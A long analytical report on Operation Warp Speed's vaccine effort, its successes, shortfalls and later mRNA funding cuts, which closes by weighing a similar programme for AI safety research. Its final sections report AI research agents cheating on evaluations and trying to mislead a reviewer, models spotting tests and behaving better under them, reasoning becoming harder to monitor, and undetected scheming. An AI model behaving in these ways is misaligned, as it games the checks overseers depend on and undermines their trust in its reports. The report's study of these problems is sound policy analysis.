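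GAO later found that the second Pfizer allocation was more than 25% smaller than the first in 51 of the 55 jurisdictions with data. The second Moderna allocation was about 65% smaller than the first in 54 of the 55. Some decline was to be expected, because the first shipments could draw on doses the companies had made before authorisation. States complained that they had planned clinics around larger numbers.

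On 19 December, Perna took the blame, telling reporters, "I failed. I'm adjusting," according to WHYY's *General sorry for 'miscommunication' over vaccine shipments*. He had approved forecasts based on the doses he expected to be ready, but fewer had passed their quality checks in time. Slaoui blamed a two-day lag that nobody had planned for, according to KFF Health News' *Operation Warp Speed Chief Takes Blame For Vaccine Distribution Error*. People familiar with the matter told NPR that Perna was taking the blame for the whole team.

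The confusion continued in January. On January 12, Azar said states should open vaccination to everyone aged 65 or over and to younger people with certain illnesses. He also said the government would release its whole supply instead of holding back second doses, and that in two weeks it would start to base each state's share on how many doses the state had used and how many older residents it had. Some state officials expected bigger shipments as a result, but on January 15 Azar said there was no reserve of second doses to release. In February, the Biden administration went back to dividing doses by adult population.

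### Who was to blame

American Affairs blames the states for giving the injections late, and says they blamed Washington for the delay. It points out that the programme had first considered having the military give the injections. In June 2020, leaders of state and local immunisation programmes wrote to Perna and Slaoui, warning that vaccinators in uniform might put people off, especially in communities that already distrusted the government. The states got the job, and Perna was open about how much he was leaving to them. In DVIDS's *Vaccine distribution strategy empowers states, jurisdictions*, he said he was asking them to do the "microplanning", which he called very difficult.

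The states had little money for vaccinating people. By mid-December 2020, the CDC had made about $340 million available to them, roughly a dollar for each American. HHS announced $200 million of it in September and $140 million on 15 December, the day after the first public vaccinations. By the end of December, HHS and the Defense Department had committed about $13 billion to the vaccine programme. State health departments had to hire vaccinators and upgrade their data systems while still tracing infections, and hospitals were full of patients. HHS announced another $3 billion for the states in January, after Congress provided the money.

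Federal planning was also weak at the local level. In September 2020, GAO urged HHS to set a timetable for a national distribution plan, but HHS had not fully done so by January 2021. Federal planning exercises focused on the states and left out some of the local health departments and clinics that would give the injections. Some hospitals did not know whether they were supposed to vaccinate local health workers who were not on their staff.

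State decisions still made a difference, because the states' results varied too much for federal mistakes to explain everything. Connecticut ignored the CDC's complicated priority groups, concentrated on older people, and became one of the fastest states.

Even so, the federal government seems to deserve more of the blame. Operation Warp Speed paid for factories and doses months before anyone knew whether it would need them. It could also have paid in advance to hire and train vaccinators, at a small fraction of the cost, and that money would have been wasted only if every vaccine had failed.

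The Biden administration put more federal effort into the last step. It opened mass vaccination sites, the largest of which could give 6,000 doses a day, sent more vaccine directly to pharmacies and deployed 4,000 active-duty troops to help, including by giving injections. State officials told GAO that the federal programmes helped people at higher risk get vaccinated. But the officials had little information about where the federal doses were going, which made it harder to allocate their own.

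### What HHS could not easily replace

The best evidence of what the military contributed is the trouble HHS had replacing its staff. The two departments agreed that HHS would take over all the work by the end of 2021. By that September, 76 military officials were working on the programme. HHS lacked people with the logistics skills to manage supplies and distribution, and it hired a contractor to find some. On 1 December, HHS had not yet taken over any of the supply and distribution work. It declared the handover complete a month later, but GAO was not convinced that the department was ready.

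Contracting was the hardest part to hand over, and the defence department agreed to keep helping with it until at least September 2023. Its officials told GAO they had cut months from the usual process, partly because senior leaders joined working meetings and reviewed documents as soon as they arrived. Even the military was short of contracting staff. Only 10 to 12 people from its main contracting office for the programme worked directly with the vaccine teams, and the office did not get permission to add about 75 more until around May 2021.

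The military's formal planning was less impressive. The programme's master schedule covered hundreds of tasks, from clinical trials to shipments, but GAO found that the May 2021 version was missing many links between tasks, so managers could not rely on it to see how one delay would affect the rest. Daily contact with the factories was probably more useful than the schedule.

The military gave the vaccine trials practical support but did not do the science. HHS officials led the team assigned to each vaccine company, and NIH staff helped companies find trial sites and volunteers. The Army, for example, delivered protective equipment and installed trailers where a site needed more room.

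The military's skill is also hard to separate from the programme's money and political support. *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group*, an article in the Journal of Advanced Military Studies, cautions that the programme never lacked resources, because the White House and Congress fully backed it. A general with that backing who asks for an aircraft or a faster visa is likely to get it, but a civilian with the same backing might have got it too.

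## What the programme achieved, and how much was due to the government

The first doses were available before Operation Warp Speed's January 2021 deadline, but the programme didn't reach its goal of 300 million doses until May or June. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. In the table below, the January figure is GAO's count of doses the companies had released, and the others are industry estimates that Bown uses.

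| By the end of | Doses supplied to the United States | Companies counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 63.7 million | Pfizer, Moderna |
| February 2021 | About 103 million | Pfizer, Moderna |
| March 2021 | More than 180 million | Pfizer, Moderna |
| April 2021 | More than 250 million | Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson |
| June 2021 | More than 360 million | Pfizer, Moderna |

Despite the slow start, Pfizer and Moderna together came close to providing the 200 million doses due by the end of March.

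The programme fell further short of Perna's more ambitious version of the goal, enough vaccine for 300 million people by mid-2021. At two doses each, the 360 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna covered only 180 million people. By September, the government had acquired 673 million doses, which GAO calculates were enough for 373 million people.

### Overtaken by Europe and India

The United States was still ahead of every economy except China when it reached 200 million doses. But the European Union overtook its total production in May 2021, and India in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made over 2.5 billion doses, Indian plants 1.6 billion and American plants about 1 billion. These figures leave out Chinese vaccines. The Serum Institute of India alone made 40% more doses than all the American plants together.

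The shutdown at Emergent's Baltimore plant was one reason. Another was that the government had ordered enough doses for Americans, and the companies had little reason to build more American capacity than those orders required. A factory network large enough to supply the world quickly would have stood idle once the pandemic ended. Pfizer and BioNTech expanded mainly in Europe, where they made nearly three times as many doses as in the United States.

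In July 2021, the government ordered 500 million Pfizer doses for COVAX, a scheme that shared vaccines with other countries, especially poorer ones. Bown notes that the $3.5 billion contract did not seem to require Pfizer to expand its capacity, so the order had to wait behind earlier ones. He thinks politics was part of the problem, because the public might have objected to large new subsidies for companies already making enormous profits.

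The programme's aim was to supply Americans, so none of this counts against it by its own standard, but it does limit what anyone can claim for its methods. India's government offered vaccine manufacturers no subsidies until April 2021, two months before the country overtook the United States. India already had the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, which seems to have mattered more for total output than early public money did. But the American approach produced doses sooner, when they were most valuable.

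### How many lives the vaccines saved

CDC researchers Steele, Couture and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccination prevented about 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospital stays among American adults between December 2020 and September 2021. In *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons*, they compared what happened with what their model predicted would have happened without vaccines.

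For each state, age group and month, they estimated how many people died and how many were still susceptible to infection. Dividing the first number by the second gave a susceptible person's risk of death. They then applied that risk to the larger number of people who would have been susceptible without vaccines.

Suppose 600,000 people in one group are still susceptible and 60 of them die in a month, a risk of 1 in 10,000. If vaccines have protected another 400,000 people in the group, then without vaccines a million people would have faced that risk and 100 would have died, so vaccination prevented 40 deaths.

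The researchers estimated that vaccines prevented 175,000 to 305,000 deaths, about two-thirds of them among people 65 or older. The true number is probably higher. The researchers assumed that the virus would have spread no faster without vaccines, so they left out unvaccinated people who escaped infection because those around them were vaccinated. They also assumed that vaccines prevented deaths only by preventing infections, although vaccines made infections less severe too.

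Steele and colleagues compare their results with those of two other teams, which found much larger effects in the first half of 2021. Gupta and colleagues did not break their estimate down by age, although the older people who were vaccinated first responded less well to the vaccines. Moghadas and colleagues included the protection that vaccination gave to unvaccinated people.

| Estimate | Period ending | Deaths prevented | Steele and colleagues' figure for about the same period |
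|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 9 May 2021 | 139,000 | 27,000 |
| Moghadas and colleagues | 28 June 2021 | 279,000 | 39,000 |

Gupta and colleagues' estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 13,000 to 266,000, but a third team also found a large early effect. *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US* (Yamana, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) modelled the epidemic county by county and estimated that vaccines prevented more than 8 million confirmed cases in their first six months. Several of Yamana's co-authors worked for Pfizer. Steele and colleagues' estimate for nearly the same period is lower, at 5.1 million infections, even though many infections are never confirmed as cases.

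D'Souza and colleagues value the 235,000 lives at $2.7 trillion, using an official figure of $11.3 million per life. That is about 150 times the $18 billion usually given as the programme's budget. However, all these estimates compare the actual vaccination campaign with no vaccines at all, and Americans would very likely have had some vaccine by September 2021 even without the programme. The programme's own contribution is only the benefit of having the actual supply instead of the later or smaller supply the country would otherwise have had.

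The number of lives saved by the programme's speed depends on when the vaccines prevented most deaths. Steele and colleagues estimate that nearly nine-tenths of the prevented deaths would have occurred after May, as the Delta variant spread. Vaccines that arrived two or three months later would still have prevented many of those deaths if they had reached most older people by August. If Moghadas and colleagues' figures are right, the early months, and so the programme's speed, mattered far more.

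Even so, the programme needed to save only a little time to be worth its cost. D'Souza and colleagues cite forecasts that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, or about $26 billion a day. If having vaccines earlier removed only a tenth of that daily cost, an $18 billion programme would pay for itself by bringing them forward a week.

### What Pfizer did without development money

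Pfizer took no development money from the United States, yet the FDA authorised its vaccine first. The company had also begun investing before the programme existed. By 9 May 2020, six days before the launch, it had announced that it would spend $150 million to make room for the vaccine in its plants.

Pfizer stood to earn a lot from a successful vaccine. The federal contracts that Bown lists for Pfizer's vaccine came to about $15.6 billion by October 2021, including the doses for COVAX, and Pfizer was also selling to many other governments. A company that foresaw even part of this revenue had good reason to hurry, especially with several rivals close behind.

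But nearly all of that prize was public money, because governments were the main buyers. The German government and the European Union had also put €475 million into Pfizer's partner BioNTech for factories and late-stage trials. Both companies benefited from the FDA's faster procedures and from legal protection against injury claims. Pfizer's success shows that a company of its size could do without Warp Speed's development money, but not that it could have succeeded without any government's help.

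Other countries' money also makes it harder to credit the United States with the remaining vaccines. Moderna, AstraZeneca and Novavax all received funding from outside the United States, including from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that pays for vaccine development. AstraZeneca's vaccine came from Oxford University, whose early work on it had British government support. American plants supplied only 4 million doses of that vaccine in 2021, while the Serum Institute of India made about 1.4 billion.

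### What Moderna could not have done alone

The case that the government made a difference is much stronger for Moderna, which had no product on the market and no commercial-scale factory. By the end of February 2021, it had supplied 55 million of the country's 103 million mRNA doses. If Moderna had been several months slower, Americans might have had only about half as much vaccine that winter.

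The loss might have been somewhat smaller in practice. Pfizer would have had one fewer competitor for scarce materials, and Moderna might have found private investors or a large partner, as BioNTech did. But Moderna would have had to find them within weeks, and its technology was unproven.

Some of the credit belongs to officials who acted before Warp Speed began. According to Bown's list, the government had already committed about $956 million to COVID-19 vaccines by 15 May 2020. This included $457 million for Johnson & Johnson and $430 million for Moderna, with smaller sums for Sanofi and for a Merck vaccine that later failed. Warp Speed mainly added much larger orders, factory capacity and help with supplies.

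### Which gains the evidence supports

The evidence for the programme's effect is strongest for early production. Companies made the same mRNA vaccines in America and Europe, but American production was ahead until May 2021, so differences in the science can't explain the lead. Bown credits the early at-risk investments with at least part of it. Some of the lead may also have come from slowing production in other countries, because priority ratings let American plants get materials before foreign ones.

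The programme also clearly increased the number of well-funded candidates. Nobody knew in the summer of 2020 which vaccines would work, so the government paid development or manufacturing costs for five companies as insurance. No company would have had a reason to pay for its rivals' vaccines in this way. Americans benefited less from the extra candidates than the planners might have hoped, since Pfizer and Moderna supplied most of the doses.

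It is much harder to show that the programme brought forward the first authorisation, because Pfizer won it without development money from the programme. The trials also finished sooner because infections surged in the autumn of 2020, and a vaccine trial needs enough volunteers to fall ill before it can produce a result. The FDA's flexibility and years of earlier research helped every company, whether or not it had a Warp Speed contract.

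No one seems to have properly tested what would have happened without the programme. Robertson (2023), in *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over*, summarises lessons from a meeting of the programme's leaders, other officials, researchers and vaccine manufacturers. He lists five methods to copy, such as using several approaches to reduce risk, but does not measure how much each contributed. D'Souza and colleagues use economic theory to explain why the programme's features should have helped. Their explanation is useful, but it is not evidence of how much those features helped.

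The government missed a chance to ask the vaccine companies what they would have done without its money. GAO reported in January 2022 that the official plan for learning lessons from the programme relied on internal staff and did not include interviewing the companies. The companies' own interests could have influenced their answers.

### Treatments and tests in the same emergency

HHS's official strategy for Operation Warp Speed also included speeding up COVID-19 treatments and tests. These efforts offer a rough comparison with the vaccine effort because they took place in the same emergency and used many of the same tools. According to D'Souza and colleagues, each had one leader for science and one for operations, backed several products, coordinated trials and paid for manufacturing at risk. But they had smaller budgets, less clearly defined portfolios and looser management.

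The treatment team first concentrated on monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made copies of the proteins the immune system uses to fight a virus. They were relatively easy to manufacture, and doctors could use them to prevent or treat infection. The team backed several, promised to pay for successful products and supported large-scale production before trials had finished. Then the virus mutated, and the antibodies soon became less effective.

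Other treatments went through ACTIV, a partnership led by NIH. Between April 2020 and May 2021 it used nine master protocols, which let several drugs share a control group. Marks had wanted this design for the vaccine trials. Although the ACTIV trials were better organised, they did not produce better products. By November 2020, the FDA had authorised four treatments for emergency use, including hydroxychloroquine, whose authorisation it had revoked in June.

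Testing in the United States began badly and was slower than in South Korea and some other countries, but it later improved. An NIH programme called Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics contributed to 32 emergency authorisations and the supply of more than 840 million tests. Zelikow and colleagues judged that the treatment and testing programmes had a "sputtering record of success". D'Souza and colleagues, who quote that judgement, call the record mixed and say a precise assessment needs more research.

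The weaker results could mean that money and central control were decisive for vaccines, that vaccines were the easier problem, or that the treatment team was unlucky with mutations. The comparison can't separate these explanations. It does show that the antibody programme used several of Warp Speed's main tools and still failed to produce a lasting treatment, because none of those tools could stop the virus from mutating.

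### How the programme ended

The two departments originally agreed to run the joint command only until 31 January 2021, and they extended the agreement twice. Slaoui left in February. In April, the Biden administration renamed the programme the COVID-19 Countermeasures Acceleration Group, and the departments dissolved it on 31 December 2021.

D'Souza and colleagues say that this is typical of emergency programmes, because people tolerate exceptions to normal procedure only while the danger lasts. In their view, the government then struggled to coordinate work on vaccines for new variants. HHS was also still short of staff when it took over. GAO found no plan for filling the gaps in four of the seven areas of work it had assessed.

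### The retreat from mRNA

Federal support for mRNA vaccines outlasted the programme by only a few years. In May 2025, HHS revoked Moderna's contract, worth nearly $600 million, to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August, HHS (2025) announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, the office that had paid for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine.

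The August decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) reports that HHS ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from some other contracts, and rejected or cancelled proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025) reports that HHS let some final-stage contracts finish but said it would start no new mRNA projects. The announcement did not cover HHS's mRNA projects outside BARDA.

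The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that the vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections. His claim has some merit if the aim is to prevent infection. Steele and colleagues assumed that the mRNA vaccines' effectiveness against infection in older people fell from 75% to 55% when Delta arrived. But the vaccines protected much better against severe illness and death, which mattered more. Politics probably influenced the decision too. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) says it followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists. Trump, president in both 2020 and 2025, had once called mRNA vaccines a "modern-day miracle", according to the same article.

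Federal policy in 2026 was less consistent than the cuts suggest. CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval* reported that by August the FDA had approved the first mRNA flu vaccine, made by Moderna. *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* (Pecci, 2026) warned that public scepticism about mRNA could limit its use. The government also seems to have kept buying COVID-19 vaccines. *CDC Awards Pfizer $1.24 Billion for Updated Covid Vaccines* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported new contracts in June, though it appeared in The New American, a conservative magazine that presented them as a defeat for Kennedy's movement.

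BARDA has also kept using pull funding, but for a different technology and on a much smaller scale. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a $150 million competition for drugs that work against whole families of viruses, such as the family that includes dengue and Zika. Nine teams won $2.5 million each in the first stage, and the next stage offers up to $52.5 million for reaching research milestones.

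Bown found that the government had apparently kept its Warp Speed promises, and the cancellations do not contradict that. The Warp Speed purchase contracts mostly called for results within a year or two. Developing a new vaccine normally takes much longer, so a company relying on federal money has to consider what the next health secretary might think of its technology.

The risk of cancellation means that the government must offer a larger prize. A company that invests C with a probability p of success needs a prize of C/p to break even, assuming that the government will pay. If there is only a probability q that the government will still honour the offer, the company needs C/(p × q). A one-in-four risk of cancellation without compensation therefore raises the necessary prize by a third. Push funding reduces the company's losses because the company receives money as it works, but it may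 still have to break up its research team when the payments stop.

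## The conditions such a programme needs, and whether AI safety research meets them

Once the vaccines had arrived, people began asking for a Warp Speed for other problems, from cancer to climate change. Azar thought many of them had misunderstood the programme, which he told Statecraft was "about execution" and "wasn't about discovery." In May 2020, more than 100 vaccine candidates already existed. People who caught COVID-19 could recover, so the immune system could evidently beat the virus, and a vaccine only had to provoke a similar response in advance. Plenty could still go wrong, but most of the remaining work was testing and manufacturing.

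D'Souza and colleagues give a fuller account of which problems suit this kind of programme. They set five conditions:

- National importance: the problem is large, and the country's leaders are willing to make it a top priority.
- Urgency: the harm mounts week by week, or there is a deadline after which a solution loses much of its value.
- Unusual coordination: no single agency could solve the problem with its normal procedures.
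- A well-defined technical goal: officials can specify what they want, and the science is mature enough to build on.
- An inadequate market: private customers would not pay enough, or soon enough, to get the thing made.

The conditions come from economic reasoning and a short list of past programmes, such as the Apollo moon landings, which D'Souza and colleagues compiled with help from a chatbot. Programmes that seem to meet the conditions can still fail, so the conditions are more useful for ruling problems out than for predicting success. The Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, which is on the list, cost $63 billion in 2023 dollars and never produced the space-based missile shield it was meant to build.

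### Why Alzheimer's disease does not qualify

D'Souza and colleagues cite a forecast that by 2040 Alzheimer's disease will be the first or second biggest cause of lost years of life in rich countries. But a company that found a cure would make a fortune without government help, and because the number of patients grows steadily, there is no sudden need to treat a whole population at once.

Alzheimer's science isn't ready for such a programme either. Azar pointed out that researchers still disagree about whether the disease comes from amyloid or tau, two proteins that build up in patients' brains, or from something else. He would support a Warp Speed for Alzheimer's once researchers understood the mechanism and only trials and manufacturing remained.

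D'Souza and colleagues would still borrow parts of the model, suggesting push funding for basic research and neglected approaches, and faster clinical trials. None of this requires a general or direct access to the White House. Congress appropriated $3.8 billion for Alzheimer's research in 2023 through the ordinary budget.

They think removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere is a much better candidate. Almost all the benefit goes to people other than the buyer, so the market will provide very little removal. Officials could also state the goal in one sentence, such as removing a billion tons a year by 2030 for less than $100 a ton.

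### Flu, anthrax and the years before 2020

Vaccine programmes during the Second World War did better where the science was mature. A wartime commission took less than two years to develop the first flu vaccine licensed in the United States. Scientists had been laying the groundwork since the 1930s, so the commission could combine what they knew about isolating, growing and purifying the virus, then work out how to mass-produce and test a vaccine. The military also wanted vaccines against anthrax and other more exotic germs, but scientists understood these germs less well, and the crash programmes failed.

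Two cases can't establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. A crash programme can pay for more laboratories and longer shifts. Money does less to speed up basic research, because the choice of each experiment often depends on the result of the one before.

The defence department and NASA rate a technology's maturity by technology readiness level, from 1 for basic research to 9 for something in regular use. D'Souza and colleagues think the middle of the scale suits a mission best, because nobody can specify the product at the bottom and it only needs distributing at the top. They estimate that mRNA vaccines were at about level 6 or 7 just before the pandemic.

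According to the Institute for Progress, research on mRNA treatments had been maturing since the late 1980s, and scientists had already used the technology successfully in animals. In the decade before the pandemic, public money had also paid for research on coronaviruses, on getting mRNA into cells and on stabilising proteins. When scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020, companies already knew how to use it to design a vaccine.

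The government had institutions ready too. BARDA had been funding emergency medical products since 2006. It had also paid to have factories on call for a pandemic, though one of them was Emergent's troubled plant in Baltimore. Most importantly, the FDA already had a way to decide whether a vaccine worked, a large trial against a placebo, and companies, officials and most doctors were prepared to accept the result. The agency's June 2020 guidance set the minimum effectiveness for COVID-19 vaccines at 50%.

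### Importance, urgency and coordination in AI safety

AI safety research could qualify as nationally important, since many leading researchers and heads of AI companies have warned of catastrophic risks. But the condition also requires leaders to act on those warnings, and budgets are a rough guide to whether they have. In mid-2025 the main federal body for testing AI models had about $10 million a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. Warp Speed's budget is usually put at about 1,800 times that amount.

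A crisis can change priorities quickly, and one may be necessary. Azar recalled that in about 2005 he and the health secretary at the time could not get $7.1 billion for pandemic flu preparation through Congress, even though they worked directly with its leaders. In 2020 money was hardly a constraint. Evidence that AI systems were taking over AI research might have a similar effect, but it would probably be more open to dispute than a rising death toll.

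The case for urgency is that AI systems may improve faster than people can learn to check them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a common plan for coping with this, in which each generation of AI systems helps researchers make the next one safe. Under that plan, the safety work has to be finished before each new release, and missing that deadline could be worse than missing a vaccine deadline. A COVID-19 vaccine that came three months late would still have saved many lives, but a safety method might be little use once a dangerous system was running.

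However, nobody knows when the important deadline will fall. D'Souza and colleagues explain that when a problem is less urgent, it's better to fund approaches in sequence, because later projects can learn from earlier ones. A crash programme gives up some of that learning to save time, which is a drawback in a young field.

The work would also have to continue after the emergency. The government struggled to coordinate work on new variants of the virus once Warp Speed had wound down, and new AI models may likewise have new faults.

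The need for coordination is easier to establish. AI labs have the most capable models and most of the compute needed to study them. Many of the people who could do the research are in universities and start-ups. Government agencies have the classified knowledge needed to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes a consortium to bring these groups together, led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. The labs would provide some of their compute and access to their models.

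### Setting a target for one measured fault

A target product profile is a drug developer's written specification of what a product must do to count as a success. The table compares a simplified profile for a COVID-19 vaccine with two hypothetical ones for AI safety research. The first has the narrow goal of reducing a single fault, deception, and the second has the broad goal of producing a model that people can trust in situations where it hasn't been tested.

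| | COVID-19 vaccine | Less deception | Trustworthy in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required effect | Prevent illness from a known virus | Stop a model stating what it knows to be false when under pressure | Behave as intended wherever people use it |
| Test | Large trial against a placebo | Secret benchmarks and simulated conversations | No accepted test |
| Pass mark | At least 50% effective | Closes at least half the gap to a perfect score | Unclear, since one failure could be disastrous |
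| Side effects to check | Allergic reactions and other harms | Lost abilities, refusal of harmless requests | Unknown |
| Time to get a result | Months | Hours or days | Perhaps only after release |

The narrow profile is realistic, because researchers have already worked to similar targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Kirchner works for Anthropic, the AI lab that makes Claude, and Chen was a fellow there.

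For each fault, the experiment went like this:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a way to retrain the faulty model and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Claude checked the code for shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agents trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
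5. A separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The agents compared results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the deception gap, while human researchers closed 20%. For a model that started at 60% on an honesty test, closing 85% of the gap would mean gaining 34 of the 40 missing points and reaching 94%.

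Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and did nothing on a third would therefore get zero. This forced the agents to look for changes that worked on every test. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

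The leading methods improved on the original model in all ten cases on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all comparisons with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to draw out bad behaviour.

The comparison with people was less fair, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to produce an idea and no chance to revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a person.

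### How a lab could pass without fixing anything

Attaching money to a target would tempt people to game it. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, they built training data that imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the reviewer.

If a target is badly designed, a lab can meet it with a useless method by resubmitting the method repeatedly. If the method has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test, a lab that submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

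The number of tests matters as well. When Chen and colleagues had the agents improve a model's score on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others. Such a programme would therefore need several different tests for each fault, some of them secret, and should limit how often anyone could try. The FDA had an easier job, because a company can't alter a virus to make its vaccine look more effective.

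### Where the broad target breaks down

The broad profile has a problem in its second row. Researchers in a vaccine trial count how many volunteers fall ill after exposure to the virus. The equivalent for a powerful AI model would be to put it in situations where it could do serious harm and count how often it did. Bowkis and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute point out that no one can do this safely. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results show about how a powerful model would behave in those situations.

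Even a safe and realistic test would need a very large number of trials to reveal a rare fault. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, testers would have to run about three million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A popular model may perform that many in a day.

Models may also recognise a test and behave better because of it. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more likely to notice a test. Automated researchers could make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. They warn that models can also pick up much subtler clues, which a human reviewer might not think to check. When a model's score improves, it can therefore be hard to tell whether its behaviour has changed or it has only got better at spotting tests.

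Good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of models, found that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results from Chen and colleagues are compatible with this, because their unseen benchmarks tested for the same ten faults. They show that a fix for deception can work on new questions about deception, but not that the model would behave well when it faced a different kind of temptation.

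Some tests of AI models may also be getting less reliable as the models improve, whereas a clinical trial does not become less reliable when the vaccine is better. Researchers often catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

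### Adding up many narrow tests

A government could try to get round this by defining a trustworthy model as one that passes many narrow tests. That would be better than nothing, but the tests would cover only faults people had already thought of. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models.

Combining results is also a problem, because studies that rely on the same theory can all be wrong together, just as vaccine candidates that shared a technology could all have failed together. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), and each has a 30% chance of missing scheming if it is present. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of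 how models behave. If that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and every study would miss the scheming if it were, the chance that all ten would miss it is just over 10%.

Bowkis and colleagues think using AI systems as researchers would make this kind of error more likely. Copies of the same model share training data and blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read. Their mistakes may also be hard to spot, because developers train models on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest. The research could therefore be convincing but wrong about the most important question, even if none of the AI systems intended harm.

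### What the market will and won't fix

D'Souza and colleagues' last condition is that the market would not deliver what is needed on its own. AI labs have commercial reasons to fix some faults. A business won't keep paying for a chatbot that lies to its customers, and the lab might be sued. Kraprayoon expects companies to deal with such visible, immediate problems. Companies are more likely to neglect expensive basic research into what models can do and why, protection against theft by foreign governments, and failures that emerge when many AI agents interact and nobody is clearly liable.

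For AI safety research, this condition tends to conflict with the need for a well-defined goal. The faults that are easiest to specify and measure tend to be ones that customers notice, so labs would probably work on many of them anyway. The government has most reason to pay for research on dangers that customers can't see, and those are much harder to specify and measure.

The overlap is not complete. A customer may notice a crude lie but miss one that a model tells only when it predicts it won't be caught, and researchers can build tests for the second kind. Labs racing each other may also delay fixes that they intend to make eventually, a failure of timing much like the one D'Souza and colleagues describe for vaccines. Still, the overlap narrows the choice of targets. Kraprayoon would reserve advance purchase commitments for research with clear technical milestones, and gives the example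 of a secure computing environment for training large models, which is closer to engineering than to alignment research.

### The case that the field is ready

The optimistic case has become much stronger in 2026. Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than the small ones in their main experiment. This time Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, acted as the researcher and tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on an audit covering all ten faults. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

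In another experiment, Anthropic had nine automated researchers work on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Results were scored on a scale where 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its supervisor and 1 meant it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. The automated researchers reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

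These results weaken the objection that a crash programme can't hurry discovery. If a thousand automated researchers can try a thousand ideas and learn from the results within a week, some of the sequential work that once took years might take months. Warp Speed is also a warning against waiting for certainty, since some experts gave mRNA vaccines almost no chance of succeeding. If there is a deadline, an imperfect method that is ready in time is more useful than a better one that arrives too late.

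### The case that it is not

All of these successes had a number to improve, but much of safety research doesn't, so somebody has to judge whether an idea is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can do this. They asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs in which the researchers judged one proposal clearly better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as guessing.

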